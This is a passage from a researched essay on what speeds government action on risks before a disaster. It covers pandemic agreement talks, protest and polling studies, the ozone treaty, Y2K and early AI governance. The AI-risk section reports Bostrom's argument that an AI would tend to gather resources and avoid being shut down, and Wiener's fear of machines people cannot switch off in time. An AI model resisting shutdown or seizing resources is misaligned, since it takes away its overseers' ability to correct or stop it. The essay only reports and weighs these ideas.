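The negotiators left the details to an annex, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted that annex, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The annex was due in May 2026, but on 22 May the Assembly gave the talks another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*).

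In July, negotiators discussed two rival models. Both include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO and binding contracts with manufacturers. Under the African countries' proposal, samples and data would stay with the country or region that supplied them, and companies would have to sign a data agreement and a benefit-sharing contract before getting access. The EU's hybrid model differs on where the material would be held and when a company's obligations would begin. The two sides also disagree about enforcement. More than 80 countries want the annex to include standard contracts. The alternative is an annex that sets minimum terms and leaves WHO to negotiate with each company later.

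Existing databases make this hard to settle because scientists already publish many sequences openly, so a company may be able to get one without signing anything. Pakistan's delegate replied in November that such access isn't the same as lawful and traceable access (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). On this view, countries would share faster if they could see what they received in return.

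One of the agreement's architects warned in September that delay could put the whole process at risk (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). After that month's round ended without consensus, several delegations told Ramakrishnan (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026) that with so much at stake there was no reason to rush. Both views are sensible, because a bad annex could last for decades and the pressure COVID-19 created will not last that long. The November round also ended without an agreed text. Governments now aim to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), more than seven years after the pandemic began.

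The United States will not be part of it. President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. The United States had been WHO's largest funder, and WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, although other members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20%.

### Budgets since COVID-19

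In September 2021, when Covid-19 was still killing well over a thousand Americans a day, the White House proposed a $65 billion programme to prepare for the next pandemic. Congress never funded it at close to that scale. The World Bank's Pandemic Fund, founded in 2022 to help poorer countries prepare, raised about $2 billion at first. WHO and the World Bank had estimated the shortfall in preparedness funding at over $10 billion a year.

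In *Experts Sound the Alarm*, Abramsky (2026) estimates that American state and local governments have lost about $11.4 billion in pandemic funding since the start of 2025. Some decline was inevitable because much of the emergency money was meant to be temporary, but health departments had been using it to pay for laboratories and staff they still needed.

The federal agencies think they have too little money. In July 2026 they published a plan asking for $53.3 billion over three years, compared with $20 billion if funding stays flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. BARDA's share would rise from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. Agencies have an interest in asking for more, and Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told CIDRAP that the document lacks a cohesive plan. But the gap is so wide that current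 funding could be too low even if the request is greatly inflated.

The largest Ebola epidemic since 2014 is happening in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By 17 November 2026 it had caused 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). In the three weeks to that date, 452 of 720 reported deaths happened outside treatment centres, a sign that health workers were finding many patients too late. As usual, the appeal for money followed the outbreak, with WHO (2026) and Africa's public health agency launching a plan in June to raise $518 million for six months of preparation and response.

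### What outlasted the panic

Downs was right that new organisations tend to survive. BARDA is twenty years old this month. Parts of the preparedness act lapsed in September 2023 because Congress failed to renew them, but it kept funding the agency. BARDA can stay open with just another year's budget, whereas somebody would have to defend a decision to close it. The International Health Regulations also stay in force by default, because they have no expiry date.

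Stockpiles do worse, because keeping them the same size takes a new decision every few years. What remains in them also depends on who sells it. A 2021 New York Times investigation found that for most of the previous decade, nearly half of the American stockpile's budget had gone to anthrax vaccine from one company, Emergent BioSolutions. This was client politics, in James Q. Wilson's terms, because the company lobbied for its product every year and nobody had a comparable interest in masks.

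Vaccine technology has lasted because it has other uses and because knowledge doesn't expire. In the early 2000s, Canadian government scientists developed an Ebola vaccine that went unused for lack of a market until the 2014 epidemic. It was ready for trials within months, and regulators approved it in 2019. It targets a different species of virus from the one now spreading in Congo, for which no licensed vaccine existed when the current epidemic began. American scientists studying MERS worked out how to stabilise the protein on the surface of coronaviruses, and companies used that method in the main COVID-19 vaccines of 2020. Several of those vaccines relied on mRNA, genetic instructions that a manufacturer can rewrite for a new virus in days. The US military's research agency had supported mRNA work since 2013, and BARDA since 2016.

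Pandemic preparedness programs survive indifference better than hostility. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Congress created a White House office for pandemic policy in 2022, but the Trump administration left it with almost no staff. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main federal public health agency, kept its budget of about $9.1 billion for 2026 because Congress refused the administration's deepest cuts. Yet the agency had fewer people who knew how to spend that money. By May its workforce was about 28% smaller than in late 2024, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026).

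## What speeds action without a disaster

Governments sometimes act on a risk before it has hurt many people, as the United States did with its 2005 pandemic plan. But something that draws attention to a problem may do little to produce rules, so evidence on attention and evidence on rules should be considered separately.

### Cues from political leaders

Most people have no time to study climate science, and many follow the signals of politicians they trust, which political scientists call elite cues. In *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012), Brulle and two colleagues combined American surveys from 2002 to 2010 into an index of public concern to find what moved it. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress called for action and fell when Republicans voted against environmental bills. The state of the economy also mattered. Extreme weather had no effect, and scientific reports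 had almost none. News coverage was important, but it mostly followed the politicians and the economy.

When Brulle and a co-author extended the data to the end of 2013, they found that extreme weather did matter, though scientific reports still did not. They warned that 52 quarterly data points were too few to settle what caused what in a model with many variables. Politicians may also speak up because voters are already worried.

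Broockman and Butler's *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?* reports an experiment in which American state legislators sent some of their constituents letters defending positions those constituents disagreed with. Opinion moved towards the legislator's view, and giving detailed reasons in the letter made little difference. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news closely were the most sceptical about global warming, but that following the news made no difference to their doubts about evolution, a subject politicians seldom discuss.

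Cues from politicians can also backfire. *Party Cues in the News* objects that Brulle's work does not distinguish between messages from a person's own party and messages from the other party, and argues that Democratic politicians' statements helped turn Republicans against climate science. For example, the Republican Robert Inglis dismissed climate change because Al Gore believed in it.

None of this research measures whether cues help pass laws. A leader who wins over only their own side may lose the few opposing votes that a bill needs, so cues probably help most when they come from leaders who would be expected to oppose action. The acid rain law passed under a Republican president who had campaigned on the environment. Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister and former chemist, warned about climate change in September 1988, and British parties fought over the subject much less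 than American ones did.

### Protest

The effects of protests are hard to measure because people protest where opinion is already changing. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used rainfall to get around this problem. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns, between 440,000 and 810,000 people joined rallies of the Tea Party, a new movement against taxes and government spending. The researchers compared places that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with places that stayed dry, adjusting for how likely rain was in each. Rain reduced attendance but was unrelated to local politics, so later differences between the two groups should come from the rallies.

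Newspapers in dry areas ran about one more article on the movement that week, roughly 20–25% above average. Eighteen months later, people in dry districts were about six percentage points more likely to support the Tea Party strongly, against a national average of 12%. The Republican share of the 2010 House vote was 1.55 percentage points higher in dry counties. House members from dry districts also cast about one more conservative vote in 2010, out of the 24 that the American Conservative Union, a campaign group, scored.

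The researchers estimate that each extra protester produced about 12 extra Republican votes (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 21). This estimate assumes that rain affected votes only by keeping people at home, but it may also have spoiled the speeches and photographs. The basic finding is more certain, because rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008 never had a combined effect as large. A similar comparison for the Women's March of January 2017 suggests that protest on the left works too. Where good weather increased attendance, turnout in the 2018 House elections was higher and candidates from under-represented groups did better.

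The Tea Party, however, wanted less government, so its success is evidence that protest can change how legislators vote, but much weaker evidence that protest can get a new rule adopted.

The American civil rights movement is a closer match, because it sought new laws. In December 1962 about 5% of Americans called civil rights the country's most important problem. By the middle of 1963, after police in Birmingham, Alabama, had turned dogs and fire hoses on marchers, 48% did. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) compared protests led by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972 with newspaper headlines, speeches in Congress, polls and votes. Nonviolent protests moved all four towards civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers. Counties near nonviolent protests gave Democratic presidential candidates 1.6 to 2.5% more of the vote. Protests in which the demonstrators used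 violence moved headlines and public concern towards crime and disorder.

Wasow also used rainfall in his study of the riots that followed Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968. He estimates that they shifted between 1.5 and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, enough to decide that year's presidential election. The range is wide partly because the same weather covers whole regions, which leaves few independent comparisons.

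Civil rights organisers often marched in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news. They chose Birmingham and Selma because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers. In effect, they arranged their own focusing events. President Kennedy proposed a civil rights bill in June 1963, a month after the Birmingham campaign, and Congress passed it a year later. It also passed the Voting Rights Act within five months of the police attack at Selma in March 1965.

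Technological risks rarely produce such pictures, since a photograph can't show that a stockpile is too small. The political scientist Ryan Enos writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial attitudes have changed greatly since the 1960s and that the riots then were far more destructive than recent ones, so the results may not apply even to today's racial politics.

### Telling legislators what voters think

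American legislators and their aides often misjudge public opinion, and correcting them with a poll costs little. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson asked 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals before a special session in summer 2008. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

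Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the data assuming that legislators share such information with one another, and estimated that the total effect was twice as large. This estimate is less reliable than the original finding because it depends on guesses about who talks to whom, and the legislature has only 112 members.

A larger attempt failed. Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 legislators to look up their constituents' opinions on a website (*Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*). In the first experiment 11% did so, and in the second 2.3% did. Those who looked were no better at judging their constituents' opinions afterwards.

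The New Mexico legislators received a short answer to a question they were about to vote on, while the others had to look up information they might never need. Some of the others may have avoided the information, but a busy legislator has good reason to ignore an unfamiliar website. New Mexico's legislators had no salary and few staff, so a free poll was more useful to them than it would be to a member of Congress with a pollster.

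Polling results can therefore change how legislators vote on a bill that is already scheduled. Neither experiment tested whether polling can get a neglected subject onto the agenda. Polling could also slow regulation if it shows that voters dislike the rule.

### Briefing legislators in person

ControlAI, a campaign group, has been trying to put a neglected subject on the agenda by meeting legislators one at a time. It wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), ControlAI reports that it contacted every member of the British Parliament without prior introductions, and that about half of those it briefed went on to support its campaign. It says it first aimed to make legislators aware of the problem and made the case for a ban later.

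*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) is the fullest assessment of the campaign. By 5 May 2026, sixteen months after it began, ControlAI had gathered 125 signatures on its statement, with about three staff working on British politicians. Ninety-three of the signatories sat at Westminster, about one in fifteen of its members, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The campaign held more than 160 meetings to get these signatures, and 48.5% of the politicians it met who did not already support it signed afterwards. The assessment also compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, including Zero Hour, a climate campaign that had gained about 45 supporters a year.

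These are an advocacy group's own figures, and lgonza and a co-author disclose that they belong to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI. There was no control group, and politicians who accept a meeting are presumably more open to the message than those who ignore the invitation. If the 48.5% applies to all 160 meetings, about 78 signatures came from persuasion in a meeting. The remaining 47 or so politicians would have signed by email or before their meeting. The statement was fairly easy to sign because it asked the government to keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems.

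Even so, a very small team seems to have got a new subject discussed. Supporters secured two debates in the House of Lords, and in March 2026 eleven MPs from three parties backed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Recruitment may have slowed since then, as Fortune (2026) still put support at "more than 125" in late July, though that could be an old count.

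The briefings have had no effect on law so far. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Legislators in the United States have a similar bill, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes both. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the British government still could not agree how far its AI rules should go. By then AI companies' staff were also issuing public warnings, so nobody can attribute the attention to the briefings alone.

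ControlAI mostly reached backbenchers, who can ask questions but rarely make policy. Government records list at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

A public campaign can speed action without a disaster. Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask in May 2005, calling for a law to cut Britain's carbon emissions every year. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs, nearly two-thirds of the House of Commons, signed a motion in support. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in November 2008, the first national law with binding long-term targets for emissions. But the public already knew about climate change, the government accepted it, and David Cameron, the leader of the opposition, was using the environment to improve his party's image. The campaign also had over a hundred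 staff and gave ministers a specific proposal to adopt.

### Ozone, 1974 to 1987

The agreement to protect the ozone layer is the best example of a binding international rule that came before any visible catastrophe. In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) endangered the ozone layer. CFCs were popular in aerosols and refrigerators because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a stray oxygen atom, and can then attack another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of them. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin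 cancer.

The industry replied that this was an unproven theory. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were harmful, which put the burden of proof on its critics. Yet consumers began avoiding aerosols almost at once, and Oregon banned those with CFCs in 1975. The US National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis in 1976, and federal agencies banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, four years after the warning. CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans, which could use other gases or a simple pump, but there was no equally cheap replacement for them in refrigerators, foams or cleaning solvents. Interest faded, DuPont cut back its search for substitutes, and by the mid-1980s world production was back to about its 1974 level.

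Meanwhile, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) organised a research plan in 1977 and started treaty talks in 1982. Governments could not agree on cuts, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed them only to research and cooperation, but they agreed to keep negotiating.

Two months later three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. Nobody had predicted this. Satellite images soon showed a hole the size of a continent.

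The industry's position changed in 1986. DuPont said that it could have substitutes within about five years if regulation made it worthwhile. The substitutes would cost more than CFCs, so nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal and cheap. A large chemical company could also expect to sell them more profitably than small rivals. American producers expected new rules at home as well, because the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, had sued the EPA and won a court-approved deadline for a decision in 1987. A treaty would at least bind their foreign competitors too.

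Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, gave poorer countries ten more years, and restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Each country that joined therefore made staying out more costly for the rest. The protocol took effect in January 1989, and its members could tighten the cuts as evidence came in. In 1990 they agreed to end production and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply.

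Historians disagree about how much the ozone hole contributed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained that it played no formal part in the talks because nobody had yet explained it. Two weeks after the signing, scientists announced convincing evidence that chlorine was responsible. But the hole had been on the evening news, and it is hard to believe that the delegates were unaffected. It probably sped up an agreement they might have reached anyway, and it certainly helped the later move from a 50% cut to a ban.

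Low cost did the most to speed agreement on the Montreal Protocol. The EPA estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of over $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Acting alone, the country would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. Those estimates put a high value on preventing deaths many decades away, but even if they were ten times too high, the United States would still have gained by acting alone. Few governments think carbon limits are worth adopting alone. A small number of companies made CFCs, and some of them could profit from the replacement, whereas an oil company has no comparable substitute to sell. Supporters of climate treaties copied the ozone negotiators' method, a general convention followed by a protocol with binding cuts, but they had no cheap substitutes for fossil fuels.

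The first binding national rule took four years and the treaty took thirteen, while the first European and American limits on carbon took 38 and 45 years.

### The Year 2000 problem

Early programmers stored years as two digits because memory was expensive, so on 1 January 2000 many computers would read the year as 1900. A computer that calculated a loan's age by subtracting 99 from 00 would get minus 99 years. Robert Bemer, a computer scientist who helped design the standard code for text, warned about this in 1971. Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, made the warning famous among programmers in 1993. Congress held its first hearing in April 1996, and President Clinton appointed a coordinator, John Koskinen, in February 1998.

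A fixed date therefore made further delay impossible to justify towards the end, because no lobby could postpone it and an organisation that failed to repair its computers would be the first to suffer. It did not produce early attention, since for most of 25 years managers could assume that someone would have replaced the old programs by 2000.

American companies and governments spent roughly $100 billion on repairs for the Year 2000 computer problem. Congress required private businesses to do very little of this work. A 1998 law protected companies that shared information about their readiness, and a 1999 law limited lawsuits over failures. Existing regulators applied the firmest pressure by setting testing deadlines for banks and taking formal action against some that fell behind.

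Little went wrong when the year 2000 arrived. Ground computers for some American spy satellites failed for a few days. The year 2000 computer bug also led a laboratory in Sheffield, England, to give 154 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Whether the repairs were necessary is still in dispute. The economist John Quiggin argues that most organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke. He points to countries such as Italy that prepared late and cheaply but had no more trouble than others. Many small American firms did nothing and also came to no harm. Defenders of the effort reply that those countries relied less on computers and used software that American companies had already repaired.

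Both sides of the debate over whether the year-2000 repairs were needed have a good case, for different systems. Tests before 2000 exposed real faults in the software that runs banks and government payments, and a bank that had lost track of its loans could not have recovered quickly. But fear of lawsuits also led companies to check equipment that didn't use the date, which was probably a waste of money. Successful prevention is hard to tell from a false alarm, but the countries that did less offer a rough comparison, which the 1976 swine flu campaign lacked.

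Few risks come with a fixed deadline. Governments usually miss the deadlines they set themselves, as they did with the health capacities due in 2012 and the pandemic agreement due in May 2024. A deadline has more force when missing it causes something to lapse or when a court enforces it, as with the EPA's decision on CFCs.

### Courts

Courts can make an agency answer a question it would rather leave open. In 1999 several campaign groups petitioned the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, saying that it lacked the power to do so and that setting limits would be unwise even if it had that power. Twelve states and several cities joined the groups in suing.

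In April 2007, the Supreme Court ruled five to four against the EPA in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. It held that Massachusetts could sue because rising seas were taking its coast, and that greenhouse gases fit the Clean Air Act's broad definition of an air pollutant. The EPA could therefore decline to act only if it found that the gases did no harm or gave a reason based on the act itself, rather than general policy objections.

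That December, EPA staff emailed the White House a draft finding that the gases were dangerous. According to *The New York Times*, officials there refused to open the message. This is very close to information avoidance in the strict sense, but their motive was clearly strategic, because accepting the document would have required them to respond.

The delay lasted until a new president took office, and the first vehicle standards came eleven years after the petition. Congress had failed to pass a climate law in that time, so the ruling changed the outcome. It also left the rules vulnerable, because a later administration could reinterpret the same statute and withdraw them, as the Trump administration did.

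In a case brought by the Urgenda Foundation, the Netherlands' Supreme Court confirmed in December 2019 that the government had to cut emissions by 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The country roughly met that target, partly because the pandemic kept people at home.

Litigation needs an existing law or right for a judge to apply, so it works better against new harms from old industries than against technologies that legislators never considered. It can also slow action, as when the US Supreme Court suspended federal limits on power plant emissions in 2016.

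### Laws that others copy

A single government can act first and give others something to copy. California's 2003 law on stolen personal data was followed by similar laws in every other state by 2018. Britain's Climate Change Act became the model for climate laws in several countries, including the one New Zealand passed in 2019. Companies speed this up when they would rather meet one strict standard everywhere than make different products for different places. Carmakers have often built cars to California's pollution limits for buyers in other states.

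It is hard to prove that governments copy one another, since neighbours may respond separately to the same problem. The political scientists Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied smoking restrictions in 675 American cities between 1975 and 2000. They found that cities learned from others' experience, imitated larger cities and held back when smokers could easily go to a restaurant in the next town. In earlier work, they found that local bans made a statewide ban more likely where health groups were strong and legislators worked full-time. Elsewhere, local bans made a state law less likely, apparently because they reduced the pressure for one.

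An early law can also provoke opponents into asking for a weaker national law that overrides it. Disputes over such overrides held up the American oil spill bill for fourteen years and are one reason Congress has not passed a general privacy law. Early laws therefore help most when they are hard to override and cheap enough for other governments to adopt without a fight.

The table ranks these accelerators by the overall strength of the evidence, starting with the strongest.

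| Accelerator | Evidence on attention | Evidence on law |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | Strong: rainfall comparisons, headlines and polls | Moderate: changes legislators' votes; no direct test on new laws |
| Telling legislators what voters think | None: tested only on a scheduled vote | Moderate: one randomised experiment, though most legislators ignored a later offer |
| Laws that others copy | Weak: seldom measured | Moderate: hundreds of cities, but local laws can also relieve pressure |
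| Cues from political leaders | Moderate: surveys and experiments, with some backlash | Weak: indirect |
| Court rulings | Weak: seldom measured | Moderate: clear effects in single cases, some later reversed |
| Cheap substitutes and a prepared treaty | Weak: interest in ozone faded before 1985 | Moderate: one well-documented success |
| A date nobody can move | Moderate: one case, with attention arriving late | Weak: prompted repairs more than rules |
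| Briefing legislators | Weak: the campaign's own figures, no control group | None so far |

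## AI risk before 2026: warnings and first rules

Governments began to act on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, more than seventy years after the first warnings. A product launch got their attention, and they acted without a disaster, a court order or a fixed date to force them.

### Warnings without an audience

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1951) told a BBC radio audience that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He gave little explanation and proposed no remedy.

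The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines worked faster than their operators could follow, so people might not realise they should switch one off until it was too late. Programs that learned checkers from past games could already beat the people who had written them after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener also worried about machines that did exactly what they were told. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles, and a machine that had learned to fight from a badly designed war game could win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

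In the mid-1960s the statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could do the same again. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces much of today's concern about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) to this idea.

No institution took up these warnings, and it is hard to blame anyone. The machines Wiener feared did not exist, whereas asbestos workers were already ill when Lucy Deane reported on them. Officials worried more that AI did not work, and Britain cut most of its funding for the field after a critical report in 1973. Nobody could have written a useful rule for the machines Wiener feared, but a government could have asked someone to watch for signs of them.

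In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. He also argued that it could be dangerous whatever that goal was, because most goals give a machine reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, a pattern known as instrumental convergence. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial, and thousands of people signed it. In August 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies asked the United Nations to protect the world from autonomous weapons. Formal talks began that November but had produced no binding rule by the end of 2025.

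The White House considered the longer-term risk in an October 2016 report. It agreed with industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that worries about it should have little effect on current policy. It also suggested that companies tell the government when they expected to reach important milestones. The White House had weighed the longer-term risk before largely setting it aside, which was defensible given what most researchers then believed.

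### What American officials cited

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examines which problems and events shaped American AI policy, using Kingdon's three streams as a guide. Schiff read 63 federal strategy documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages, and labelled paragraphs by the events, problems and solutions they mentioned. Nearly 96% of the events were economic, military or technical, such as a rival country's investment or a computer's victory at a game. Only ten documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, although the press had reported wrongful arrests and crashes of self-driving cars. The documents hardly mentioned warnings from famous people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

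Fifty-seven of the documents raised ethics, but it was the leading theme in only 12, compared with 40 for innovation. The problem they identified most often was that the country might fail to realise AI's benefits. Officials often treated public trust as a way to get people to adopt AI. Schiff suggests that they took up concerns that seemed to have a technical fix, such as privacy, more readily than those that would have required wider change, such as inequality.

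Schiff labelled the documents alone, so nobody checked his judgements, but the imbalance is too large for a second reader to have reversed it. Nearly all the documents came from the executive branch, which leaves out Congress.

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether legislators pay attention to AI after the public does. He collected 4.9 million Twitter posts with the tag #AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. In weeks when public posting was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about 22% more than their usual seven posts. When members' own posting rose by an equivalent amount, the public posted only 2% more. A second model, which allowed for delays and included the *Times* articles, gave similar results.

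The public's posts about AI's economic promise had a statistically significant link with those of Congress, but its posts about AI's ethics did not. The true effects could still be the same, because the estimates were 20% for economic promise and 13% for ethics, and Congress produced only about two posts a week on each. People who tag their posts #AI also aren't typical of the public, and some outside event may have prompted both groups to post.

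Legislators' interest in AI ethics seems to have come from somewhere other than the public. The share of their AI posts that discussed ethics rose from almost zero in early 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, while the public's share rose only from about 5% to 8%.

### A window without a disaster

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had 100 million monthly users by January, according to *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023).

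*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event. It was sudden, and officials learned of it at the same time as everyone else. It harmed few people directly, but Birkland's definition of a focusing event also covers signs of greater harm to come. Unlike an oil spill, it had no obvious culprit, and many people liked it. It therefore gave an opportunity to those who wanted to promote AI as well as those who wanted to restrain it.

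*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The parties disagreed less about what AI would do than about what governments should do. The release of ChatGPT between the surveys may not explain the whole increase, because the second survey took place just as prominent researchers were issuing public warnings.

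Legislators also introduced more AI bills. Hatz and colleagues report that the number in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and passed 14.

### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another letter, which asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major laboratory announced a pause. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading AI scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Views on AI Existential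 Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll, conducted for an advocacy group, in which 70% of American voters agreed with the sentence.

The chief executives' signatures made the warning harder to dismiss as the fear of outsiders, but also harder to trust, because their companies kept building the systems. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and her co-authors responded to the pause letter by arguing that regulators should deal with harms already happening.

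Academics led much of this debate. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examines 74 opinion articles about AI published in Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14. The sample is small, but it fits the American pattern, in which scientists gave the warnings and politicians took them up later.

### Britain changes course

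In March 2023 the UK government published a policy paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach to AI, with existing regulators in charge and no new law. By June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced a world summit on AI safety. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, analysed the role of ideas in this change and concluded that the sense of crisis and talk of a threat to humanity led the government to alter its approach.

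The timing supports her, and so does the summit's subject, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. But ChatGPT, the open letters and Sunak's wish to give Britain a leading role all came within months of each other, and a study of one country cannot separate their effects. The change was also limited. *UK AI Governance at a Crossroads* (Unver and Odusola-Stevenson, 2025) found that Britain still relied on existing regulators more than two years later. Talk of extinction had much more effect on how ministers spent their time and money than on what companies had to do.

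In an earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, Cheung (2024) argued that regulators should not let dystopian visions distract them from more mundane harms, such as those to journalism. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no such distraction among the public but did not test officials.

The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It was the first high-level international political process on advanced AI, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test new models, and several other countries followed.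 The institutes could examine an unreleased model only if its developer agreed.

### The first binding rules

Two days before the summit, President Biden issued an executive order on AI. It used a 1950 law on defence production to require developers to report to the government any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and share its safety test results. Biden could act quickly because an order did not need Congress, which had no bill close to passing. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) counts six hearings on AI oversight before one Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, but Congress passed no comprehensive law.

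The European Commission had already proposed an AI Act in April 2021. Its draft banned a few uses of AI, such as government "social scoring" of citizens, and put most of its duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending. It barely covered models that people could use for many purposes. After ChatGPT was released, the European Parliament added rules for such models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, which wanted to protect or attract young AI companies, pushed for self-regulation instead, but the final compromise kept binding duties.

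The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models, by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The EU adopted the act in June 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. That was fast for such a long and disputed law, in large part because lawmakers had begun work on it before the release. Earlier work also sped up the American oil spill law of 1990.

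### The retreat

California tried to go further in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and pay for yearly outside audits. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and several leading Democrats in Congress opposed it.

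Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He asked for empirical evidence, the demand at the centre of the dispute over "evidence-based" policy, and objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Philosophers have raised a deeper objection. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that concern this great needs an equally strong argument, and challenges the claim that advanced AI would tend to seek power. Requiring tests can make sense even if that claim is only possibly true, but the objection is stronger against heavy liability.

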